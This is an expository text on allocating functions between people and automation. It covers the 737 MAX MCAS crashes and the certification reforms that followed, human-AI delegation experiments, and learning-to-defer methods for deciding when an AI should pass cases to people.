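The simulated pilot dropped the extra monitoring when busy or working opportunistically. This is plausible, but it isn't independent evidence about real pilots, because the modellers had given most monitoring a low priority and left these checks out of the opportunistic style.

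### Automation outside its limits

The modellers wanted to measure how long each division of tasks left the automation outside the conditions it was built for. This is simple where a designer has stated the limits. Otherwise, they inferred it from the automation's failure to reach its targets while working as specified. They measured how long the aircraft was more than 400 feet from its planned vertical path, how long it was more than 10 knots above or 15 knots below its commanded speed, and how long it needed to descend faster than the division allowed.

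In the late-descent flights, the controller gave permission to descend about two to three and a half minutes after the ideal moment. The aircraft then had to lose height quickly to meet the restrictions ahead. It spent an average of 621 seconds off its vertical path under the highly automated division of tasks and 650 under the mostly automated one, compared with about 435 under each of the others. A pilot who set the descent rate directly could command a steeper descent than the computer, which was limited to a programmed maximum.

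With a tailwind, the order reversed. Keeping to the path now took constant small corrections, and the computer made them better than a pilot who looked only occasionally. The order also reversed for the number of air traffic restrictions broken under each division. A designer who tested only one of these conditions would have picked the wrong division for the other.

The late-descent result also depends on what the pilot knows. The pilot could have raised the computer's maximum descent rate, but the modellers assumed that the pilot would not notice this limit, to represent how hard such automation is to understand. The simulation shows what happens when a pilot misses the limit, but not how many real pilots would miss it. Training or a better display could make pilots aware of this one setting.

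No real pilots flew in the experiment, and the group counted its metrics as validated if they detected problems that researchers already knew about. That is a modest test, because the people who built the model knew about those problems too. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh note in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* that designers can also take the metrics from realistic simulators with people in them, or from real operations. That would be much better evidence for the figures that depend most on the pilot's behaviour.

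### Responsibility and changing divisions

In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) propose that designers mark two kinds of point on a description of the whole system: decision points, where a person or machine has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where that person or machine identifies the consequences of its decision. At Cali, selecting the waypoint was a decision point. A responsibility point should have followed before the aircraft turned, with someone checking where the new route led. Marking these points would show a designer which choices lack such a check, but not whether the person checking has the time or knowledge to do it well.

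Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, hold that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system. That rules out treating an AI component the way the Georgia Tech group treats a certified autopilot. In their example, an AI schedules road maintenance. Highway engineers might need a new role confirming its schedule, or traffic managers might have to take on scheduling as well, and either change could require more coordination with everyone else. Human oversight is therefore another task to allocate, and it has to pass the same tests from Feigh and Pritchett as any other task.

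Some researchers propose changing the division during operation. Johnson suggests computing the metrics on board to identify when a different division would suit the situation better. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) proposes allocating functions using trust in each person or machine, which rises or falls with the team's performance. Trust has three parts: capability (whether the party can do the job now, in its own or its teammates' opinion), predictability (the probability that it will complete the function successfully) and integrity. This definition of predictability is closer to an error record than to what the pilots at Nagoya lacked, since a machine can succeed almost every time and still surprise its supervisor when it fails.

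Changing the division during operation also has a drawback, because people then have to keep track of who is doing what. Feigh and Pritchett describe this as a trade-off between adapting to events and keeping the work predictable.

### When the component is learned

The descent model worked because engineers could list the rules the automation follows, which nobody can do for an AI that reads mammograms. In the descent automation, for example, when the airspeed is 10 knots above plan, the computer prompts the pilot to add drag, and if the aircraft is still more than 400 feet off its path, the computer stops following the path and holds the speed instead.

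Simulation is still useful here. A screening programme can run the trained AI on old scans, feed its answers into a model of the reading room, and count the scans that each radiologist would read and the disagreements that would go to arbitration. The programme can also list the functions for which a radiologist is responsible but the AI makes the decision. None of this requires understanding how the AI works. But the AI has to exist first, so the designer loses some of the benefit of testing a division of tasks before anyone builds the technology. The programme also has to rerun the simulation after the AI is retrained.

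Finding the AI's limits is harder. The modellers knew to test a late descent because the computer had a known maximum descent rate. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions under which a learned component fails, and a simulation can test only the conditions that someone thought to include or that the old scans contain. Failures may also go unnoticed. The instruments show within seconds that an aircraft can't reach its target altitude, but an AI outside its limits can still label a scan normal with high confidence. The metric would need the correct diagnosis for each scan, which may take years to emerge.

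The supervisor also can't time the checks as the simulated pilot does. The formula for when to look at the waypoint next works because an aircraft can cover only so much distance in a minute. Nothing comparable limits how soon a mammography AI could make its next mistake, so a radiologist has to check every scan, check a sample, or rely on the AI's own confidence to pick out the doubtful ones.

Johnson also acknowledges that truly unexpected events were hard to model, because the modellers had to write the pilot's responses in advance. To simulate a radiologist working with an AI, they would have to write in how often the radiologist accepts a wrong answer and how that changes after months of mostly right ones. They would need to get these figures by watching radiologists work with the AI, because if they guessed, the simulation would give a precise error rate for the pair that depended on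 the guess.

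## The Boeing 737 MAX: what designers assumed pilots would recognise

When Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct a failure of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false sensor readings, killing all 346 people on board.

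MCAS used no machine learning. It followed fixed rules that engineers had written, so Boeing could explain anything it did. The crashes are therefore a test of whether that kind of understanding is enough to divide work safely.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. A wing that meets the air too steeply stalls, meaning that it loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter this tendency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both crash investigations, and the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

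1. MCAS could act only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. It acted when the angle of attack, as measured by either of two sensors, passed a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. It then moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

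A single sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, however often the pilots corrected it. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. This also disabled the electric trim they used to adjust the stabiliser, so they then had to adjust it by hand.

### The job that Boeing gave the pilots

Under US rules, a manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be, from minor to catastrophic, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the result. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated unintended MCAS action in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. A major failure should be rare, and might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload.

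That rating depended on how pilots would respond. Drawing on FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill. It also assumed they would act at once to relieve the force on the control column. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which was to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand.

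Boeing had pilots try this in an engineering simulator, with the stabiliser moving at the rate and for the time that MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the column getting heavier. In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS to act at lower speeds as well, had pilots evaluate it again and kept the rating.

Nothing else was wrong with the simulated aircraft. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a faulty sensor because it was studying how pilots respond to unintended MCAS action, whatever the cause. One test can cover many faults that produce the same movement, but only if the faults make no other difference to what the pilots experience. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and distorts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which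 triggers further alerts. An airline crew would have to identify the unintended MCAS action among these other problems, which the pilots in the simulator did not face.

Boeing had also reasoned that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But once a crew started correcting the movement, MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts with pauses between them, which may have made it look less like a runaway.

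FAA guidance for test flights allows about one second for the pilot to recognise a fault and up to three more to react. According to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's review, *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), an international panel found that manufacturers seemed to design aircraft on the assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within those four seconds. The panel identified no studies that supported the guidance, and pointed out that a test pilot knows which fault is coming.

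### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew, so there are three flights to compare.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| FAA instructions on the fault | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | Issued four months earlier |
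| Cutout switches | Used and left in cutout | No use reported | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed, 189 deaths | Crashed, 157 deaths |

On all three flights, the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts came on, and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were retracted.

The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight corrected several of these movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings. The NTSB does not mention any report of the automatic trimming, the symptom that pointed to MCAS.

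The next crew also corrected each nose-down movement, but the last few only partly. At one point they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to correct it about 12 seconds after the push started, three seconds after it had ended. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would have stopped it less than halfway through. The captain fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. They then had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim corrections, which suggests that someone had switched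 the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### What the crews knew about MCAS

Before the Lion Air crash, pilots had little chance to learn about MCAS from Boeing. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian crash, told the US Senate that the FAA had let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual in 2016 (*Statement of Michael Stumo*, 2020). He said the company wanted to avoid simulator training.

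Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described what pilots might notice if a false reading caused repeated nose-down trim, including growing force on the column. Pilots were to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The NTSB does not establish what the Ethiopian pilots had read, but they did find the cutout switches.

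The earlier Lion Air crew recovered without having been told about MCAS, because the captain worked out from its behaviour which switches stopped it. The Ethiopian crew found the same switches and still lost the aircraft, so knowing the remedy was not enough. Three flights can't show how much the information helped, because the crews differed and the sensor error was much larger on the Ethiopian flight.

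Knowing more about MCAS might well have saved Lion Air 610, whose crew kept control for several minutes. Pilots who knew that MCAS activates again five seconds after each correction would have had a reason to look for another way to stop it. If they had also known that it works only with the flaps retracted, they could have left the flaps extended.

Knowing that a system exists is only a small part of what a pilot needs to take over from it. The pilot also has to recognise that the system is causing the trouble, predict what it will do next and deal with the state it has left the aircraft in. On the Ethiopian flight, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but did not reverse the trim it had already applied, and they also disabled the electric trim that the pilots could have used to reverse it. Bainbridge's observation that operators need more skill than usual when they take over applies especially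 here.

### Whose misunderstanding made the division unsound

The designers' misunderstanding of the pilots did more to make the division of work unsound than the pilots' ignorance of the machine. It came first, and it probably contributed to that ignorance, since a manufacturer that expects any trained crew to recognise a fault without a special procedure has little reason to describe the system behind it. Boeing gave MCAS the authority to move the stabiliser and left the pilots responsible for the flight path, but they could hardly supervise a function that nobody had told them about.

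The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. Pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The earlier Lion Air crew coped, which suggests that a trained crew could, but the "major" rating made sense only if almost every crew would. Even that crew identified the problem only after several nose-down pushes.

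If Boeing had described MCAS fully, crews would have had a better chance, but their safety would still have depended on an untested belief about how well they could diagnose a fault among several alarms. If Boeing had tested ordinary crews with a faulty sensor and seen them struggle, it would have had grounds to rate the hazard as more serious. It could then have made MCAS compare the two sensors before acting, leaving pilots with less to recognise.

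The FAA, which certified the plane, had accepted the assessment. Stumo testified that the FAA's acting head admitted in 2019 that the agency and Boeing had failed to designate MCAS as a safety-critical system.

Being able to explain the software did not prevent any of this. An engineer could have traced a false sensor reading to MCAS, the stick shaker and the airspeed alerts, but the stabiliser assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include the stick shaker or the alerts. Designers often can't trace a learned component's failures this way, so they depend even more on watching representative users respond to those failures.

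### The seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. In brief, the FAA should:

1. Make Boeing revisit any 737 MAX assessment that assumed an immediate, correct response, consider every alert that could accompany the failure, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same for all other transport-category aeroplanes with US certification.
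3. Tell foreign regulators about this and encourage them to consider it.
4. Develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into its regulations and guidance.
6. Develop standards for cockpit tools that make clear which failure matters most.
7. Require such tools on transport-category aircraft.

Most of these concern what designers know about pilots, but the last two concern what pilots can see of the machine during a failure. Seeing this helps pilots more at that moment than a paragraph they read months earlier.

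A government special committee also suggested that manufacturers tell airlines what their safety assessments assume, and that airlines monitor whether those assumptions hold in service. Abbott (2021) summarised the suggestion for an FAA advisory group in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities*. Under such a scheme, the earlier Lion Air flight could have served as a warning, provided the crew reported the automatic trimming.

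### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The manufacturer must support these assumptions with test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus.

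However, the ban starts only on the day after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review of pilot-response assumptions. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the FAA decides which of the review's recommendations are necessary for safety and so need regulations. The agency can therefore delay the ban by not acting.

A separate provision addresses the missing information about MCAS. It requires flight manuals to describe any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and what to do if that system fails. A manufacturer that knowingly violates this requirement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

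Response time is also an incomplete measure of what went wrong. The crew of Lion Air 610 countered one push after another, so a test that timed only their first correction might have passed them. But they apparently never identified the cause or switched off the motor. GAMA therefore recommends that the measured time include recognition as well as reaction.

### What counts as realistic

In early 2021, the FAA was starting a review of research on pilots' response times. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the agency, found little usable data, partly because manufacturers rarely publish theirs. Simulator studies from the early 1980s suggested allowing pilots 8 to 11 seconds to respond to an alert that demands immediate action. Pilots took two or three seconds to notice the alert, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to begin.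 In a later study of a collision-avoidance system, pilots prepared by an earlier warning responded in under two seconds on average.

Pilots take longer to respond to events they don't expect. In one experiment that Cardosi and colleagues describe, the autopilot unexpectedly levelled off during a descent to keep the speed within limits. Only 7 of 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, after 18 seconds on average. When the cockpit displayed a cue that a pilot's input conflicted with the automation, all of them responded correctly. The study was small and its pilots came from a French aerospace school, but it supports the NTSB's case for better diagnostic tools.

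Cardosi and colleagues warn that simulator results are a best case, and that response times depend on the task, the setting and the pilots. A manufacturer therefore has to measure a realistic time for the failure in question, using pilots like those who will fly the aircraft, rather than look one up in a table.

The 2020 law requires evaluations to include pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines. Several FAA evaluators told Cardosi and colleagues that including foreign pilots makes the results harder to interpret, since the FAA does not control their training. This concern is reasonable, especially because some of these tests use only two or three airline crews. But both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, and excluding foreign pilots would leave out many of the people who will have to take over.

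### Where the reforms stand in 2026

The method for measuring response times is still less settled than the changes to the aircraft. In 2023 GAMA wanted industry to develop the method, which would give manufacturers a large part in deciding how regulators judge manufacturers' assumptions. GAMA published a method for predicting flight crew errors in December 2024. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in March 2025, reported closer scrutiny of assumptions about response times but did not announce that the ban had begun. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) was still calling for new standards that June for people who have to intervene in autonomous systems.

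In August 2026 the FAA certified the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 in October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the MAX 10 was the first commercial aircraft to be approved under the law's full requirements. Even so, the ban on unrealistic response times may not have been in force, because that depends on the separate regulations.

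The MAX 10 has an improved angle-of-attack system. From October 2027, any newly certificated 737 must have similar protection and better crew alerting, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. The required changes include a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Both give the crew less to sort out in an emergency, regardless of how much time the FAA decides pilots need to respond.

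## Experiments in which people and an AI pass images to each other

The 737 MAX pilots had to recognise that a machine was failing. A person who chooses which cases to hand to an AI also has to recognise which ones they would get wrong themselves. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested how well people make this choice, and how well an AI chooses which cases to hand to people, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*.

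### One hundred images

The task was to identify what a photograph showed. The researchers used 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and offered ten possible answers for each. Every answer came with a name and 13 example pictures, so participants needed no training. The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier that gives each possible answer a score that serves as its estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

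In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group classified all the images alone. Another could press a button to delegate any image to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but never seeing its answers. These participants earned five cents for each correct answer, whether theirs or the AI's, so they had no financial reason to keep an image.

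The last group also classified all the images alone. The researchers used its answers to calculate what would have happened if the AI had delegated to people. They paired the AI with each person in turn. If the AI's highest score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, they counted the person's answer. Otherwise they counted the AI's.

| Arrangement | Participants | Images classified correctly |
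|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 77.0% |
| People alone | 149 | about 72% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI delegated to people (calculated afterwards) | 146 | 87.0% |
| Ceiling: either the AI or the person was right | – | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did slightly better than people who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. They would have done better by delegating everything, since the AI alone scored 77%.

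When the AI delegated, the pair came within three points of the highest accuracy possible from choosing between their two answers. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so even people who were poor at the task usually helped. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value from 0.65 to 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%.

The gain was possible because people and the AI often failed on different images. If their errors had been unrelated, the ceiling would have been about 93%, so some images were hard for both. Jordan's idea that people and machines complement each other works here because the AI's score indicates whether to believe the person or the AI.

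However, nobody in the 87% arrangement received a delegated image. The participants saw easy and hard images mixed together and didn't know which of their answers would count. People who receive only the hard images might concentrate more, or they might tire.

### Why a good strategy barely helped

People might delegate badly because they dislike relying on an AI, because they haven't thought of a good strategy, or because they misjudge their own ability. A second study, with 453 new participants, was designed to distinguish between these explanations. All participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to delegate. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image its members rated below 4. For a third group, the software delegated those images automatically.

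| Condition | Images delegated | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Participants followed the advice and delegated more than twice as much, but accuracy rose by less than three points, so reluctance to use the AI can't explain the poor results. Only the enforced strategy did significantly better than free choice, and neither strategy did significantly better than the AI alone.

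Fügener and colleagues concluded that the problem was self-assessment, which they call metaknowledge. They measured each image's difficulty by how many people in the first study had classified it correctly when working alone. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right, participants were less certain about the harder ones and delegated them more often. Among the other 41, their certainty was not clearly related to difficulty. They were about as sure of the images most people got wrong as of those most people got right.

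People assessed themselves poorly, but they were right more often when they were more certain. In the free-choice group, accuracy on the images people kept was 43% at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. The finding about hard images compares averages for each image, so it doesn't directly measure how well each person predicted their own mistakes.

Two other things may have limited the gain. Some participants under the enforced strategy seem to have reported certainty 4 so they could keep images. The strategy also relied on the AI's average accuracy of 77%, but the AI may have been less accurate on the images people found hard. If so, passing on those images may have helped little, even when people were right that they didn't know the answer.

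Feedback did not help in a study of 289 people in 2021. Half of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% in the other half, and accuracy was about 54% in both groups. Such low accuracy makes this weak evidence about professionals. The researchers attribute it to careless work by Mechanical Turk participants during the pandemic. They think long-term debriefing like that given to airline pilots might still improve self-assessment.

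Better knowledge of the AI would not fix this problem. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right, while their general AI literacy had no reliable effect. Such beliefs can change how much people delegate, but choosing the right cases also depends on what people know about themselves. People may have a similar weakness with newer systems. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks with generative AI, cites evidence that people who rely more on such AI detect fewer of its errors without becoming less confident. Von Zahn and colleagues have tested whether explaining the model helps people choose which cases to delegate.

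### Deriving the deferral rule

The rule that the AI followed in the first study comes from a short argument. For a particular case, let *a* be the probability that the AI's answer is right and *h* the probability that the person's is. Overall accuracy is the average, across all cases, of the probability that whoever answers the case is right. It is therefore highest when the AI keeps every case where *a* ≥ *h* and passes on the rest.

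Nobody can observe *a* or *h* for a single case, so a designer has to estimate them. The AI's confidence score, *s*, can stand in for *a* if it is calibrated. The simplest estimate of *h* is *H*, people's average accuracy on similar cases. The rule becomes:

keep the case if *s* ≥ *H*

In the first study, *H* was 0.717. The AI's best scores averaged 0.769 and it got 77 of the 100 images right, so its scores matched its accuracy on average. Calibration also requires them to match at each score level. The 87% result suggests that the scores were at least good enough to sort the images.

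Applying the rule requires the AI's scores, evidence that they are calibrated, and an estimate of how often people err. It doesn't require knowing why the AI or a person chose an answer. A designer could apply it while seeing only the AI's answers and scores, provided they had enough cases with known answers to check the AI.

Perfect calibration isn't necessary either, as long as each score falls on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose people are right 72% of the time and the AI is overconfident, so only 72% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If its accuracy rises steadily with its score, the designer can move the threshold from 72% to 90% and divide the cases just as calibrated scores would. But the designer has to compare the scores with correct answers to find the right threshold.

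This version of the rule treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the time people spend. If the burden of asking a person is *k* times the harm of one error, the AI should keep the case when *s* ≥ *H* − *k*. If *H* is 0.72 and *k* is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.67. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary recall, the designer has to compare the expected harm of each choice instead of its accuracy.

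The same argument applies when a person delegates to an AI. The person should keep a case when they are at least as likely as the AI to be right. The participants knew the AI's average accuracy, but on hard images their certainty was a poor guide to their own accuracy. The AI delegated better because its confidence scores were a better guide to its accuracy, not because it used a more sophisticated rule.

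### A worked example

Suppose that an AI reports high confidence on 70% of cases and gets 95% of them right. It reports low confidence on the remaining 30% and gets 40% of them right. People are 72% accurate on both kinds of case. The AI alone scores

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 78.5%

Under the deferral rule, the AI keeps the confident cases and people take the rest:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.72 = 88.1%

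Now suppose that conditions change, perhaps because of a new camera, and accuracy on the confident cases falls to 65%. The AI still reports high confidence, and nobody notices the change. The combination then scores

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.72 = 67.1%

This is worse than the 72% that people would achieve alone. If the model's confidence scores had fallen along with its accuracy, the rule would have passed every case to people. The people in the system would have trouble noticing the problem, because they receive only the low-confidence cases, where nothing has changed.

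Checking a random sample of the cases the AI keeps would reveal a fall in accuracy this large. A sample of 50 should contain two or three errors before the change and about 17 after it. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% would take a much larger sample, and in some fields the correct answers aren't available quickly. Someone who knew which features the AI relied on might predict the fall, but would still need to measure the new error rate to know where to set the threshold.

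In another study, in January 2021, Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of the 100 images. The AI's accuracy dropped from 77% to 54%, and people working alone scored 48%. The researchers then simulated the AI delegating images to people. With a confidence threshold of 0.50, the pairs reached about 63%, and they beat both the AI and people alone even at the old threshold of 0.717. Presumably the AI's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy, at least enough to identify many of its errors. Lowering the resolution is therefore a fairly mild test of the rule, since the damaging change in the worked example leaves the AI just as confident as before.

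### What happens when people receive the delegated cases

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested delegation with images that an AI had actually selected for people. They trained one model to classify distorted pictures of 16 kinds of object and another to predict whether a person would classify them correctly. The system delegated an image when the second model's confidence was higher than the first's. Some of the 196 participants received 20 delegated images and knew the AI had delegated them, some received delegated images without knowing this, and the rest received images chosen at random.

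Participants who knew about the delegation got 84.5% of their images right, and those who didn't got 83.7%. The AI would have scored 60% on the same kind of image. Over the whole test set, people and the AI together scored 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The overall gain was modest because the AI delegated only about one in six images, judging from these scores.

People who worked on random images scored 67.1%. The AI had chosen images that suited people, so a higher score on those images wouldn't show that delegation made anyone better at the task. Participants who received the chosen images also felt more capable and were more satisfied with the work, whether or not they knew about the AI.

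Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that what people know about a case the AI passes to them can matter. Their participants looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and passed it on if the score fell between two thresholds. The researchers chose thresholds that gave high accuracy while passing on about 1% of the photographs. Each participant judged 80 of these. For each photograph, they knew that the AI had passed it on, knew the AI's guess, knew both, or knew neither.

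People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. The researchers had chosen the 80 photographs so that the AI's guesses were right only half the time, so participants had little to gain from seeing them and could be misled. It is less clear why knowing about the deferral helped here but not in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. A longer look may help more with an animal on the horizon than with a distorted picture. In any case, people's accuracy when working alone may not carry over to work in which an AI chooses their cases.

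### Learning where people err

The simple rule uses one average for human accuracy, although people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" to address this. Earlier systems, going back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, could decline a case for a fixed penalty, regardless of who would then receive it. The paper showed that using a fixed penalty is equivalent to assuming that the next decision-maker performs equally well on every case.

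The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. A system with a fixed penalty for passing on cases would send those tumours to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The paper's method therefore trains the model on the errors of the whole system, counting the model's error when it keeps a case and the doctor's when it passes the case on. The method can also reduce unfairness by passing on fewer cases from a group that the human decision-maker is biased against.

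In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the best rule has the same form as before, but with a separate human estimate for each case *x*:

keep the case if *s*(*x*) ≥ *h*(*x*)

Mozannar and Sontag show why an obvious way to apply this can fail. The method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when people are right, then compare their confidence. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, a person handles one group perfectly, and the model for the task is too simple to learn both. If it is trained on every case, it may do badly on both groups. Training it only on the group that the person doesn't handle would work better.

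The method therefore trains the model to do the task and, in the same training, to learn when to defer to a person. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer". For each training example, it is rewarded for giving weight to the correct answer and, if the person was right, to "defer". Training it to defer requires a record of which cases people got right, but not their reasons.

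One test used a simulated average person who classified small photographs with 95.2% accuracy. Comparing two separately trained models gave a combined accuracy of 95.1%, no better than that person alone. The new method, joint training, gave 96.3%. Its AI classified 52% of the photographs itself, instead of 79%, but was right on 99.2% of them. The two methods performed about equally well at detecting abusive tweets, so joint training doesn't always help much.

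The tweet test also showed that a combination can be less fair than its parts. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the two error rates. The simulated person's gap was 0.03. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap rose to 0.45. A designer who knew only their separate records would not have known this.

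Later work has made the division of cases between people and AI more accurate. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, found that earlier methods could miss an error-free division even when one existed. They proved that finding a good division is computationally hard in general, even for simple linear models, and offered an exact method for problems of moderate size. Collecting human answers is expensive, so Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, developed ways to choose the cases where those answers would be most useful.

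A person and an AI can also work on the same image together. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, used a mathematical model and image-classification data to work out how to use limited human time. In the best arrangements, the AI classified the easy images alone, people classified the hard ones alone, and people had the AI's help with images on which both performed about equally well. A Swedish breast-screening trial used an AI score in a related way, to decide how many radiologists read each scan.

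Deferral depends on human performance and can also change it. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns that a learned deferral rule may send people mostly one type of case, especially if some types were rare in the training data. People tend to miss a target more often when they seldom see it. If a screening AI sent radiologists very few scans with cancer, they might become worse at finding it. Deferral can also cause delays. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass questions to a limited number of experts, where the penalty for deferring another question depends on how busy the experts already are.

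Human accuracy also varies during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 83% of normal mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their system estimates a person's current accuracy from the time and recent results, and handles more cases itself when that accuracy drops. They tested it on simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, it raised combined accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. When they replayed the three annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

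No clinician has yet worked with this system, and the researchers exaggerated the drift in their chest X-ray simulation so that differences between methods would show up. The system learns about a person only from the cases it passes to them. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops deferring cases to them, it receives no data that would show when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only to decide who takes each case.

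## Whether explaining a model improves the decision to hand over a task

Fügener and colleagues found that people delegate badly because they misjudge which cases they will get wrong. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, found that explaining the AI can help, even though an explanation describes the AI and not the person. In their experiments, participants either did each task themselves or handed it to the AI, and only some had first seen how the AI worked.

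### Estate agents and apartment prices

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments each, using eight features such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listed price, and the ten most accurate agents won €50. For each apartment, the agent first chose whether to predict the price or delegate the prediction to an AI trained on more than 8,000 other listings. The agents didn't know how accurate the AI was and couldn't see its prediction before choosing. They then predicted all four prices anyway, so delegating saved no work.

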